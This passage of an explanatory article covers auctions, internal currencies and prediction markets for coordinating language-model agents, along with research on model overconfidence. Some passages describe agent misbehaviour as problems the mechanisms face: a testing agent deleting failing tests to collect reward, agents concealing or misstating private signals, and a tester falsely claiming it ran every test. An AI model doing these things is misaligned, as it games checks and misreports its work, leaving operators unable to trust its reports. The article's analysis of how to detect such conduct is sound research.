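The central router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the task descriptions and assigned the models. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the first run's lead over GPT-5.2 came mainly from using several models, not from the bidding. They attribute the second run's weaker result mostly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won tasks that other models would have done better. But the two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, a gap as large as any other in the table, so the ranking is unreliable.

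Better tools made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of these tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, which the live market did not allow.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Newer models have since replaced all six, but later studies give little reason to think that the problem has gone away. Even within the same generation, whether models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder programming tasks. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 per cent on average, but it succeeded on only 22 per cent of the tasks. With a $2 penalty for failure and $0.10 in token costs, it would bid about $0.12 for work on which it needed $7.55 to break even. GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of the underconfident GPT-5.2, gave its finished work a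 73 per cent chance of being correct, against an actual 35 per cent. A correction learned on easy jobs could therefore make bids on hard jobs worse.

In an earlier experiment, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates.

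Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Payment by result requires agents that are not averse to risk, but many of the models were. The experiment ran with the models' hidden reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what they could learn with it on.

More recent models still tend to be overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, much as a bidder would. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in a physical or simulated environment. Before they began, the models generally predicted near-complete success.

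Models are also still poor at forecasting their own costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems and found correlations of at most 0.39 between forecast and actual token use. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model's most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Forecasting can also be expensive, and an auction needs a forecast from every bidder. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, although GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 per cent as much.

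Newer models have different biases. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. The models' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Running time differs from token use, but an operator that routinely raised agents' resource estimates because older models guessed too low could now be making those estimates less accurate.

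### Better estimates

Training can improve a model's estimates of its own chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model according to how closely its stated confidence matched the result. Most versions of the reward used a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest average score when they report their true beliefs. In simulated household tasks, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

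The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, as a bidder needs to do. In a separate test on shopping tasks, a reward that was not a proper scoring rule worked about as well as rewards that were, so the improvement there seems to have come from training on results rather than from the incentive to be honest. An auction produces such results, but they improve an agent's beliefs only if someone trains the agent on them or the agent can learn from its record.

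It is unclear how far such gains carry over to new kinds of work. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that revising the software around GPT-5.5 improved the model's forecasts on command-line tasks from the same family but produced no clear gain on independent tasks.

Another option is to leave the forecast to a separate program. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, each seller used a small neural network to predict whether its language model would answer a question correctly. The auction beat five centralised methods of choosing a model on all six sets of questions, sometimes narrowly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 0.785 on a measure of quality across different costs, compared with 0.783 for the best alternative. Good private information would improve the results much more, but the sellers had little of it. The score rose to 0.900 when the researchers gave sellers partial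 access to the correct outcomes, but only to 0.786 when they gave them information from similar past questions, which a real seller could have.

In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts quality and speed before the auction, so the assignment does not depend on the agents' confidence. But the platform may miss information that only the agent or its owner has. Fradkin and Krishnan propose a compromise in which the operator weights each bid by the agent's past accuracy, much as advertising auctions adjust bids for predicted relevance.

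An operator can also ask others who have used the agent how well it performed. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* points out that an agent may honestly believe it succeeded when the customer thinks it failed. If an agent claims a 93 per cent success rate, the shop could therefore rely on reports from previous customers whose jobs were similar to its own.

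## Internal currencies that assign credit among agents

A task auction pays one agent for one job, but many results come from several agents working in turn. Computer scientists call the problem of dividing the reward among them the *credit assignment problem*. Suppose the shop earns 60 credits when a release works, and a coding agent, a testing agent and a review agent all worked on it. An equal split would pay the tester 20 credits even if it did nothing. Paying only the last agent would give the coder no reason to write good code. The operator could pay each agent based on how much worse the release would have been without it, but if the release needed all three, each could claim the full 60 credits.

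An internal currency assigns credit among agents through trade. Each agent buys the unfinished work from the agent before it and sells it to the agent after it. An agent profits if it leaves the work in a state that the next agent will buy for more than it paid. The credits don't need to buy anything outside the system, because they only determine which agents act and which survive.

### The Hayek machine

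John Holland's *bucket brigade*, from the 1980s, already passed payments backwards along a chain of simple rules. In 1996 Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, introduced the Hayek machine, which put such payments on a stricter economic footing. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a later version. Each agent is a small computer program with its own wealth, and the agents solve a problem through a series of auctions:

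1. Every agent simulates its program on the current state of the problem and estimates the value of the state it would produce.
2. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the house, which stands outside the economy.
4. The winner acts, then collects any reward from the environment and the winning bid in the next auction.

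Suppose the winning bids for the shop's release are 10, 20 and 40 credits, and the release earns the reward of 60.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 10 to the house | 20 from the tester | 10 |
| Tester | 20 to the coder | 40 from the reviewer | 20 |
| Reviewer | 40 to the tester | 60 as the reward | 20 |

The three profits and the house's 10 credits add up to the reward. If the tester had damaged the code and the reviewer had noticed, the reviewer might have bid only 15. The tester would then have lost 5 credits, while the coder kept its profit. But if the reviewer had missed the damage and bid 40, the tester would have kept its profit of 20 credits and the reviewer would have lost 40 when the release failed. Credit reaches the right agent only if the next buyer can judge what it is buying, so the system relies on poor judges running out of credits.

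An agent with enough wealth also creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy starting money and later takes about a tenth of its profit. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below the amount it started with. A small tax on computation discourages wasteful programs.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the Hayek machine on Blocks World, a puzzle where agents copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks among three stacks. Only a complete copy earns a reward. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence, while the other learning methods they tried reached eight blocks at most. These runs had a built-in function that counted the blocks already in place. Without it, the machine still managed stacks of about 50 blocks.

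The bids in a real chain were less tidy than in the shop's example. In one sliding-car puzzle, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The rising bids show that the agents recognised when they were nearing a solution. The agent that won the last two auctions overpaid and lost about 0.7 on this puzzle, but it was making a profit on others.

### Property rights and conservation of money

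The machine follows three principles: each thing of value belongs to an agent, trades are voluntary, and any money one agent pays goes to another. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents accept only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total payment from the environment.

In the shop's chain, a new tester must outbid the current one, perhaps by paying the coder 25 credits instead of 20. The new tester profits only if the reviewer pays more than 25 for its work. The reviewer now pays 40, and will pay more only if the new tester has made the reward larger or more likely. An owner that expects to do better by continuing can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else and paying itself.

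Holland's system lacked clear ownership. Many rules acted at once and shared the reward, so a rule could gain by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. The shop would have the same problem if it split a bonus among all agents that touched a release, because an agent could earn a share by changing a code comment just before the deadline.

Holland's system could also create money from nothing, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's 1987 system conserved money but did not fully protect ownership, so agents could steal from one another.

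Issuing new money makes an agent's wealth an unreliable measure of its useful work, because other agents can spend that money on worthless work. Suppose the shop gives every new testing agent 30 free credits. If new testers kept spending them on code that never led to a working release, the coder that wrote it could still grow rich, and its wealth would depend on how many inexperienced testers arrived.

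Baum and Durdanovic tested the effects of breaking their own rules. When they introduced new agents with outside money, or when a bug created money, the agents exploited the new source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a high tax drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed and the agents behaved almost at random. They also replaced the rule that the highest bidder wins with a lottery weighted by the bids, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping its property. In those runs, the agents never solved puzzles larger than six blocks.

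These experiments show that the principles were necessary in the Hayek machine, but they are not sufficient for success. In 2001 Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version and found it hard to stabilise. They started the economy with five agents that Baum and Durdanovic's original had learned. Together these agents could solve any Blocks World puzzle, and the economy reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. Progress slowed sharply once agents could have children, probably because each child automatically outbid the experienced agents. When the economy had to learn its own agents, it typically stalled at five blocks.

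The rebuilt version differed from the original in several ways, such as allowing each agent only one rule, which may explain part of the failure. It did solve a small maze that required the agents to remember one fact. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents before shrinking to eight that worked together.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the idea with language models. All the agents in a population run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent's prompt consists of a condition for when it should act and instructions for what it should do. At each step, the model checks every agent's condition against the current state of the task. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins, pays the previous winner and acts. The last agent to act receives the reward for the result.

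Unlike in the Hayek machine, an agent's bid never changes. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival at the first step where it is eligible. If its rivals bid 12 and 20, it might bid 20.5. This wins the newcomer its first auction, so the system can test it at least once.

Competition between generations adjusts prices. Suppose winning at a certain step brings in 40 credits on average. An agent that bids 20.5 makes a large profit, so the system copies it, and its children enter with slightly higher bids and take over its work. Bids keep rising this way until they approach 40. An agent that bids 41 loses money and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids end up close to the value of the best possible agent for the step. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that the system always has some chance of creating an agent nearly that good.

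Fixed bids worked better than bids the language model chose itself. That fits the evidence from *MarketBench* that models misjudge their own chances of success. But fixed bids are less precise, because each one averages over easy and hard cases, whereas a Hayek agent calculated a new bid for each situation.

Between tasks, agents periodically pay rent, so an agent that never wins eventually runs out of money. A model then writes new prompts, either by varying the richest agent's prompt (which the paper calls exploitation) or by correcting a failed agent's prompt (exploration). In the science tasks, one successful family's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations.

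Economy of Minds controls its money supply less strictly than the Hayek machine does. New agents receive starting wealth, and the published procedure does not deduct it from a parent's. To limit the damage, the system removes any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restores the survivors' earlier wealth and runs the task again. But an agent that overpays during several tasks before it goes bankrupt has already passed some of its starting wealth to others. Since bids are fixed, agents cannot exploit this by bidding more, which may be why the economy did not break down as Baum and Durdanovic's did.

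### Mean and best results

Qi and colleagues tested the economy in five domains, usually with agents that could each do only part of the work. In financial research, for example, each agent had one of four tools. They compared the economy with agents that could do the whole task, including GEA, in which such agents improve by sharing experience, and with a debate among limited agents with no market. For a programming task aimed at reducing the cost of moving data between clouds, they mainly compared it with OpenEvolve, which improves programs by evolution.

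| Domain | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one complete agent |
| Financial research, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | 50.0%, GEA or debate |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3, averaged over 24 designs | Not given | 43.1, one complete agent |
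| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, OpenEvolve |

Qi and colleagues report that training raised the mathematics accuracy of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, above the 51.9 per cent of a single complete agent. The main results table does not label 57.0 as the best run, but a later table does, and gives a mean of 43.9, eight percentage points below the single agent. The single agent's score is also an officially reported figure, not a result from the same experiment. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the researchers' own institute, repeats the 57 per cent without saying that it is a best result.

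The mean may somewhat understate how well the trained population performs. In the science tasks, it covers versions of the population saved during training, and if the mathematics mean does too, it includes populations that were only partly trained. But picking the best result by its test score overstates performance. The evidence supports the claim that training greatly improved a group of weak agents, whose replies were each capped at 64 to 256 tokens. It does not establish that the group usually beats one agent without that cap.

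The comparisons also do not account for how much computing each side uses. A group makes many model calls for each problem, including one per agent at each step to check whether that agent should act. According to John, the researchers still plan to compare groups and single models with equal computing budgets.

Financial research had only 20 test tasks, so one task is worth five percentage points. The economy's mean lead over GEA and debate is half a task. The same caution applies to the experiments in which Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system:

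| Version, financial research | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No correction of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered performance by less than one task on average, while removing either way of creating new agents lowered it by about four or five. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from rewriting prompts and replacing failed agents. The auction still matters indirectly, because wealth determines which agents the system copies, but the experiment provides little evidence that prices are a good way to choose which agent acts next.

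### Chains with different owners

One operator ran all of these agents, so none of them needed to make a real profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* points out that Economy of Minds selects agents by wealth, but its agents do not choose how to participate based on what would earn them more. Independent owners would make that choice, and they would also have to cover their computing costs.

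Getting agents to bid honestly conflicts with keeping the total number of credits fixed. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that the bidding rules in earlier bucket brigades and Hayek machines led to the best overall result. They used second-price auctions, in which an agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Suppose a reviewer agent bids 40 credits for code from a tester agent, and the next-highest bid is 30. The reviewer pays 30, but the tester should receive 40 if its payment is to reflect the full value of its work, so the other 10 credits must come from somewhere else.

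Chang and colleagues closed this gap by giving every agent an exact copy, which makes the top two bids equal. They proved that the agents are then in equilibrium when each bids the total future reward that its action makes possible. But the winner pays the full value of its purchase and makes no profit, so no owner would have a reason to join such a market, let alone supply a copy of its own agent.

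Too little competition is worse. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* simulated a chain of translators with a final reward of $1. With one agent for each pair of languages, the only possible buyer at a step could bid almost nothing. The seller could not cover its computing costs and went bankrupt, which left the agents before it without a buyer, and eventually the whole chain failed. In a second-price version, the platform had to add $0.88 at one step to keep money flowing. Several competing agents with slightly different costs restored the market without a subsidy. Only two of the four bidding methods worked with two agents per step, but all four worked with four agents.

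A larger test used eight search agents with access to different collections of documents and a ninth agent that wrote the answer. This market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent on the same small model and 78.8 per cent for a single agent on a larger model, which cost about ten times as much as the market. Small neural networks set the bids and learned from each agent's profits. Accuracy was only 40 per cent with a different learning method, so the market's advantage depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. A central language model also scored each agent's relevance to the task, and if the agents had independent owners, those owners would have to trust that model.

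### What the currency rewards

Even payments that divide credit accurately divide only the reward that the environment provides, so the agents adapt to that reward even where it differs from what the operator wants. Suppose the shop earns its 60 credits when a release passes its automated tests. If a testing agent deletes a failing test, the release is almost certain to pass, and the reviewer will pay nearly 60 credits for it. The tester makes a large profit, and Economy of Minds would use the tester's prompt as a model for new agents.

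Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eventually removes "malicious" agents, which they define as agents that consistently bid more than their actions bring in. The tester that deletes tests brings in more than it bids, so it is not malicious by this definition and stays in the population.

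## Prediction markets as a way to elicit honest forecasts

When a tester deletes a failing test, other agents may know that the release will break once customers use it. But an internal economy that pays for passed tests gives them no reason to tell the shop. The shop could give them a reason by paying for accurate forecasts.

The obvious rule, paying an agent in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the shop asks an agent for the probability *r* that a release has no serious bugs, then pays *r* dollars if it has none and 1 − *r* dollars if it has some. An agent that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to earn 68 cents if it reports 0.8, but 80 cents if it reports 1.

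### Scoring one forecast

A proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting honestly, removes this temptation. The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, pays *a* + *b* ln *r*, where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *a* makes taking part worthwhile, and *b* sets how much money depends on the forecast.

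The proof takes a few lines. If an agent believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, its expected payment is

*a* + *b*[*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)]

As *r* increases, this payment changes at the rate

*b*[*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)]

The rate is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the agent does best by reporting exactly *p*. With *b* = $100 and a belief of 0.8, reporting 0.95 instead would cost the agent about $14 on average.

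The proof assumes a risk-neutral agent, as does payment by result in an auction. A risk-averse agent would report a probability closer to 0.5 than it believes, because the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives the agent a higher chance of winning a fixed prize.

### From a scoring rule to a market

If the shop scores ten agents separately, it pays ten times and gets ten different forecasts. An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes other problems with it. Traders have to find someone to bet against, and a sensible trader should wonder what the other side knows. If only one agent knows anything about a release, the others should not bet against it, so its information never reaches the price.

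Hanson's solution, the *market scoring rule*, keeps one current forecast that anyone may change. A trader that changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The trader cannot affect the old forecast's score, so a trader that trades only once still does best by reporting its belief.

Suppose three agents in turn raise the forecast for a clean release from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. If the release is clean, they receive *b* ln(0.60/0.50), *b* ln(0.75/0.60) and *b* ln(0.90/0.75). These add up to *b* ln(0.90/0.50), the same amount one agent would have received for making the whole change. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many agents trade. If the market starts with equal probabilities for *n* outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, which happens when the last forecast gives the true outcome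 a probability of 1. For a yes-or-no question with *b* = $100, the maximum loss is about $69.

The same rule can also run as an automated seller of shares, as Chen and Pennock (2012) explain in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in the first outcome, *q*₂ in the second and so on, the seller uses the cost function

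*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A buyer pays the amount by which its purchase raises *C*. The current price of a share in outcome *i* is the slope of *C*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*))

The prices always add up to 1, so traders can read them as probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the price gives *b* ln *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − *C*(*q*). If outcome *i* happens, a trader's profit is the number of shares of *i* it bought minus the rise in *C*. This equals the change in the logarithmic score, so buying shares is equivalent to changing a forecast.

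### One trade, with and without a budget

Suppose *b* is $100, nobody has traded yet and the price of "this release is clean" is $0.50. A testing agent believes the probability is 0.80. It should buy until the price reaches $0.80, since after that each share costs more than the agent thinks it is worth.

At a price of 0.80, exp(*q*₁/*b*) is four times exp(*q*₂/*b*), so the agent buys 100 × ln 4, or about 139 shares. *C* rises from 100 × ln 2 to 100 × ln 5, so the purchase costs about $92. The shares pay $139 if the release is clean, for a profit of $47, but the agent loses the $92 if the release has a serious bug.

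Now suppose that the agent has only $50. It runs out of money when the price reaches about $0.70.

| | Enough money | Budget of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Final price | $0.80 | $0.70 |
| Shares bought | 139 | 83 |
| Profit if the release is clean | $47 | $33 |
| Loss if it is not | $92 | $50 |
| Expected profit, if the true chance is 80% | $19 | $17 |

The agent believes the probability is 80 per cent, but the shop sees a forecast of 70 per cent and cannot tell from the price whether the agent was unsure or short of money. Larger budgets would fix this but would also let a badly informed agent move the price further.

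Several traders together can overcome the budget limit. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, give conditions under which two traders with the same beliefs move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget. The logarithmic rule has this property in markets like the one above, but the quadratic rule, which is also common, does not. Two testers with $50 each could therefore bring the price to $0.80 under the logarithmic rule. But if both testers run on the same model and have read the same code, the second adds money without adding any new information.

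### Wealth as weight

If agents keep their winnings, repeated betting moves money, and with it influence, to those that forecast well. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows how this happens when traders bet against one another with no sponsor. In its model, every trader follows the *Kelly rule*, betting the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

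Suppose two agents have $500 each. Agent A believes that a release has a 90 per cent chance of being clean, and agent B believes 50 per cent, so the price is $0.70. Under the Kelly rule, A stakes two-thirds of its money on a clean release and B stakes two-sevenths of its money against it. If the release is clean, A ends with $643 and B with $357. If they hold the same beliefs about the next release, its price will be about $0.76, closer to A's view. If the first release has a bug instead, A is left with $167.

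After each result, the agents' shares of the wealth change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each agent's share acts as the probability that it is the right one to believe. In a simulation with 100 traders, an event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those that had always put its chance at about two-thirds. The price had therefore adjusted to the results, although no trader had changed its estimate.

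Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of results. They measure a forecast's error as −ln of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Over any number of questions, the market's total error exceeds any given trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With ten equally rich agents, the market's total error is at most 2.3 higher than the best agent's, which is a negligible amount per question after a thousand releases.

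According to *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014), the total harm an uninformed trader does to a market's forecasts over many rounds cannot exceed its initial budget, while an informed trader can expect its budget to grow. An operator could therefore start unfamiliar agents with small budgets and let them earn more influence.

This shift of wealth can be extreme among language-model agents. In an experiment by Qian, three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet repeatedly on the same hidden fact. One saw the fact directly, and the other two saw it through sensors that were wrong 10 or 25 per cent of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent that saw the fact directly had at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs.

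In a companion test, however, wealth did not reliably reflect knowledge. Two agents with identical information should have ended up equally rich, but in two of the four runs that Qian could score, they did not. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so a single chance difference in their answers could permanently bankrupt one of them. Limiting the size of each bet would reduce this risk and slow the concentration of wealth. Slower concentration matters when agents know different things, because a bankrupt agent can no longer correct richer agents on the subject it knows best.

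### Learning from other traders' prices

A market is most useful when no single agent has the whole answer. Each agent must work out what the others know from how they move the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Each agent saw only some of the signals, but together they always had enough information to know the answer.

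The markets used Hanson's logarithmic rule with *b* = 100, and each agent had £1,000. The prompts showed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents did not have to calculate this. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets with eight models in twelve teams. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The four versions of the problem, which Galanis calls information structures, differed in how much the agents had to infer. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

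| Version | The answer is Yes if | Each agent sees | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are Yes | One signal | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are Yes (one is No) | One signal | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes (and they are) | One signal | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes (all three are) | The two signals the others are named for | 22.2% | 16.7% |

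In the easy version, the first agent sees a Yes and calculates a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the other two signals is also Yes, so it moves the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer that the first saw a Yes, since it would have moved the price to 0.25 after a No. If the second agent's own signal is also Yes, it knows the answer and can push the price to 1.

In the very hard version, an agent must draw an inference from a price that does not move. The first agent sees the second and third signals, both Yes, and sets the price at 0.50 because the answer depends on the first signal. Had it seen two Nos, it would have set the price at 0. The second agent sees the first and third signals, both Yes, and leaves the price unchanged. The third agent sees the first two signals and must infer the third. If the third signal were No, the second agent would have known from the 0.50 price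 that the second signal was Yes, and would have moved the price to 1. All three signals must therefore be Yes, so the answer is No.

In the first wave, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of about 98 per cent in the easy and medium versions, about 75 per cent in the hard one and 50 per cent in the very hard one. The 75 per cent may overstate the agents' ability, because the less capable teams tended to drift towards a price of 0.75 in both harder versions, although the right answer was Yes in one and No in the other.

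In the very hard version, 30.3 per cent of markets across all the January teams ended confidently wrong, compared with 10.4 per cent for the stronger April models. But the share that ended close to 0.50 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 per cent. A price of 0.50 is less dangerous to an operator than a confident error, but it gives them nothing to act on. People in comparable experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. Newer models have since replaced the April ones, so the limit may have changed.

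Galanis also varied the conditions of trading. Three changes had no detectable effect on accuracy:

- **Communication.** Letting agents post public comments did not help, although truthful comments would have revealed the answer.
- **Duration.** Markets with six or nine rounds were no more accurate than markets with three.
- **Strategic prompting.** It made no difference whether the prompt told agents to maximise their profit in the current round or over all rounds.

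The experiment could have detected fairly small average effects of communication and moderate effects of duration, so its failure to find either is informative. It could rule out only large effects of strategic prompting. The agents' failure to use the extra opportunities explains these results better than economic theory does. The theory predicts no effect from any of the three because fully rational traders would reach the right price anyway, but these agents often did not reach it.

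The agents' messages support this reading. Agents wrote about twice as many words in their private reasoning as in their public comments, and they revealed their signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The prompt mentioned these as possible final rounds, but the pattern held even when the agents knew the market would last nine rounds. The first two agents did not reveal more on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the first wave had found. Accuracy did not improve, and the agents concealed or misstated their signals more often.

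Poor forecasting also cost the agents money. If all had traded as the theory predicts, each would have gained £25 on average at the sponsor's expense. Instead, they lost an average of £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. The market scoring rule satisfies the participation constraint only for agents whose trades improve the forecast on average, so most owners in this experiment would have done better to stay out.

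In some cases, trading would not reveal the answer even if the agents reasoned perfectly. Suppose a patch works only if two servers run the same software version, and two agents each know the version on a different server. If there are two equally common versions, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent. Neither has a reason to trade at a price of $0.50, although together they know the answer. Galanis avoided such cases by using only questions for which trading should reveal the answer.

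An operator that can see the agents' evidence can put it all in one prompt instead of running a market. Qian tested a puzzle similar to the two-server example, in which neither of two signals was informative without the other. An agent that saw both recovered about 90 per cent of the available information. The case for a market is therefore strongest when separate owners hold the evidence and will not share it without payment.

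### Money tied up until the answer is known

Markets on distant events have a further problem, because a trader's money stays locked up until the question is settled. Suppose a share costs $0.50 and a trader believes it has a 60 per cent chance of paying $1. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the answer comes tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents would earn nearly 11 cents in a bond paying 4 per cent a year, with much less risk. So a well-informed trader may see that the price is wrong and still not trade to correct it.

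The missing trades also bias the price. If an unlikely event trades at 10 cents, betting on it ties up 10 cents a share, while betting against it ties up 90 cents. Traders who think the price is too high therefore have more reason to stay away than those who think it is too low. At high prices, the opposite is true, so prices for distant events tend to drift towards 50 per cent.

Two large public prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on money tied up in bets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested this remedy in 400 simulated markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 agents that had $10,000 apiece. The agents bet on an event whose true probability was 5 or 95 per cent, and each saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability. They traded with one another for ten rounds, then invested their remaining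 cash in a safe asset that paid 4 per cent a year or a risky one that paid 10 per cent on average. The prompts set the event's settlement either four days or two years away.

| Time until settlement | Interest on bets | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
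| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error and drove most of the money out of the market. Paying interest removed about 83 per cent of the added error and brought most of the money back. Gaps between buying and selling prices were still wider in the two-year markets, so trading was still somewhat harder.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller than the roughly six points that Maresca's theoretical model predicted. One possible reason is that the agents had equally good information about near and distant events, which real traders seldom have. The experiment may also understate the problem, because Maresca left out cautious agents after pilot runs showed that they rarely entered the market. An operator might need to attract those agents. The two-year wait was also simulated only by a line in a prompt and a change in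 the returns, so the experiment could not show how owners behave when their money is unavailable.

Most questions that are useful to a shop are settled quickly. A market on tonight's test run ties up an agent's budget for a few hours. A market on whether a software library will still have a maintainer in two years would tie up money that the agent could use for paying jobs in the meantime, so the shop would have to pay interest or accept that few agents will trade.

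### Asking about patches and reports

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a patch will cause a serious bug within a week of release. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a sponsor minimises its expected cost by setting the starting price to match its own belief. If 90 per cent of past patches were sound, the shop should price "sound" at $0.90 to start. With *b* = $100, its expected cost is then at most about $33. If it started at $0.50 instead, it would pay $69 whenever the agents found the answer. The cost of a single patch can be higher, reaching $230 if the shop starts at $0.90 and the agents correctly become certain that the patch is faulty.

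The shop must also choose *b*. An agent that can find out for certain whether the patch is sound expects to earn about a third of *b* from this starting price. If a thorough investigation costs $3 in computing, *b* must be more than about $9 to give an agent a reason to investigate. An agent that repeats the work after the price has moved earns almost nothing, so the shop saves money but gives agents little incentive to provide a second opinion that confirms the first.

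The shop can then use the price to decide whether to pay for a human review. If a review costs $50 and would prevent a bug that costs $1,000, it is worthwhile whenever the market price implies more than a 5 per cent chance of a bug.

A market can also test whether a report is true. Suppose a testing agent reports that it ran every test and all passed. The shop opens a market on whether an independent rerun will give the same result. An agent that noticed the tester skip half the tests can profit by betting against the report, and the shop learns of the problem without reading the tester's logs. This only works if someone can check the result afterwards, and it becomes less reliable when traders can influence that result.

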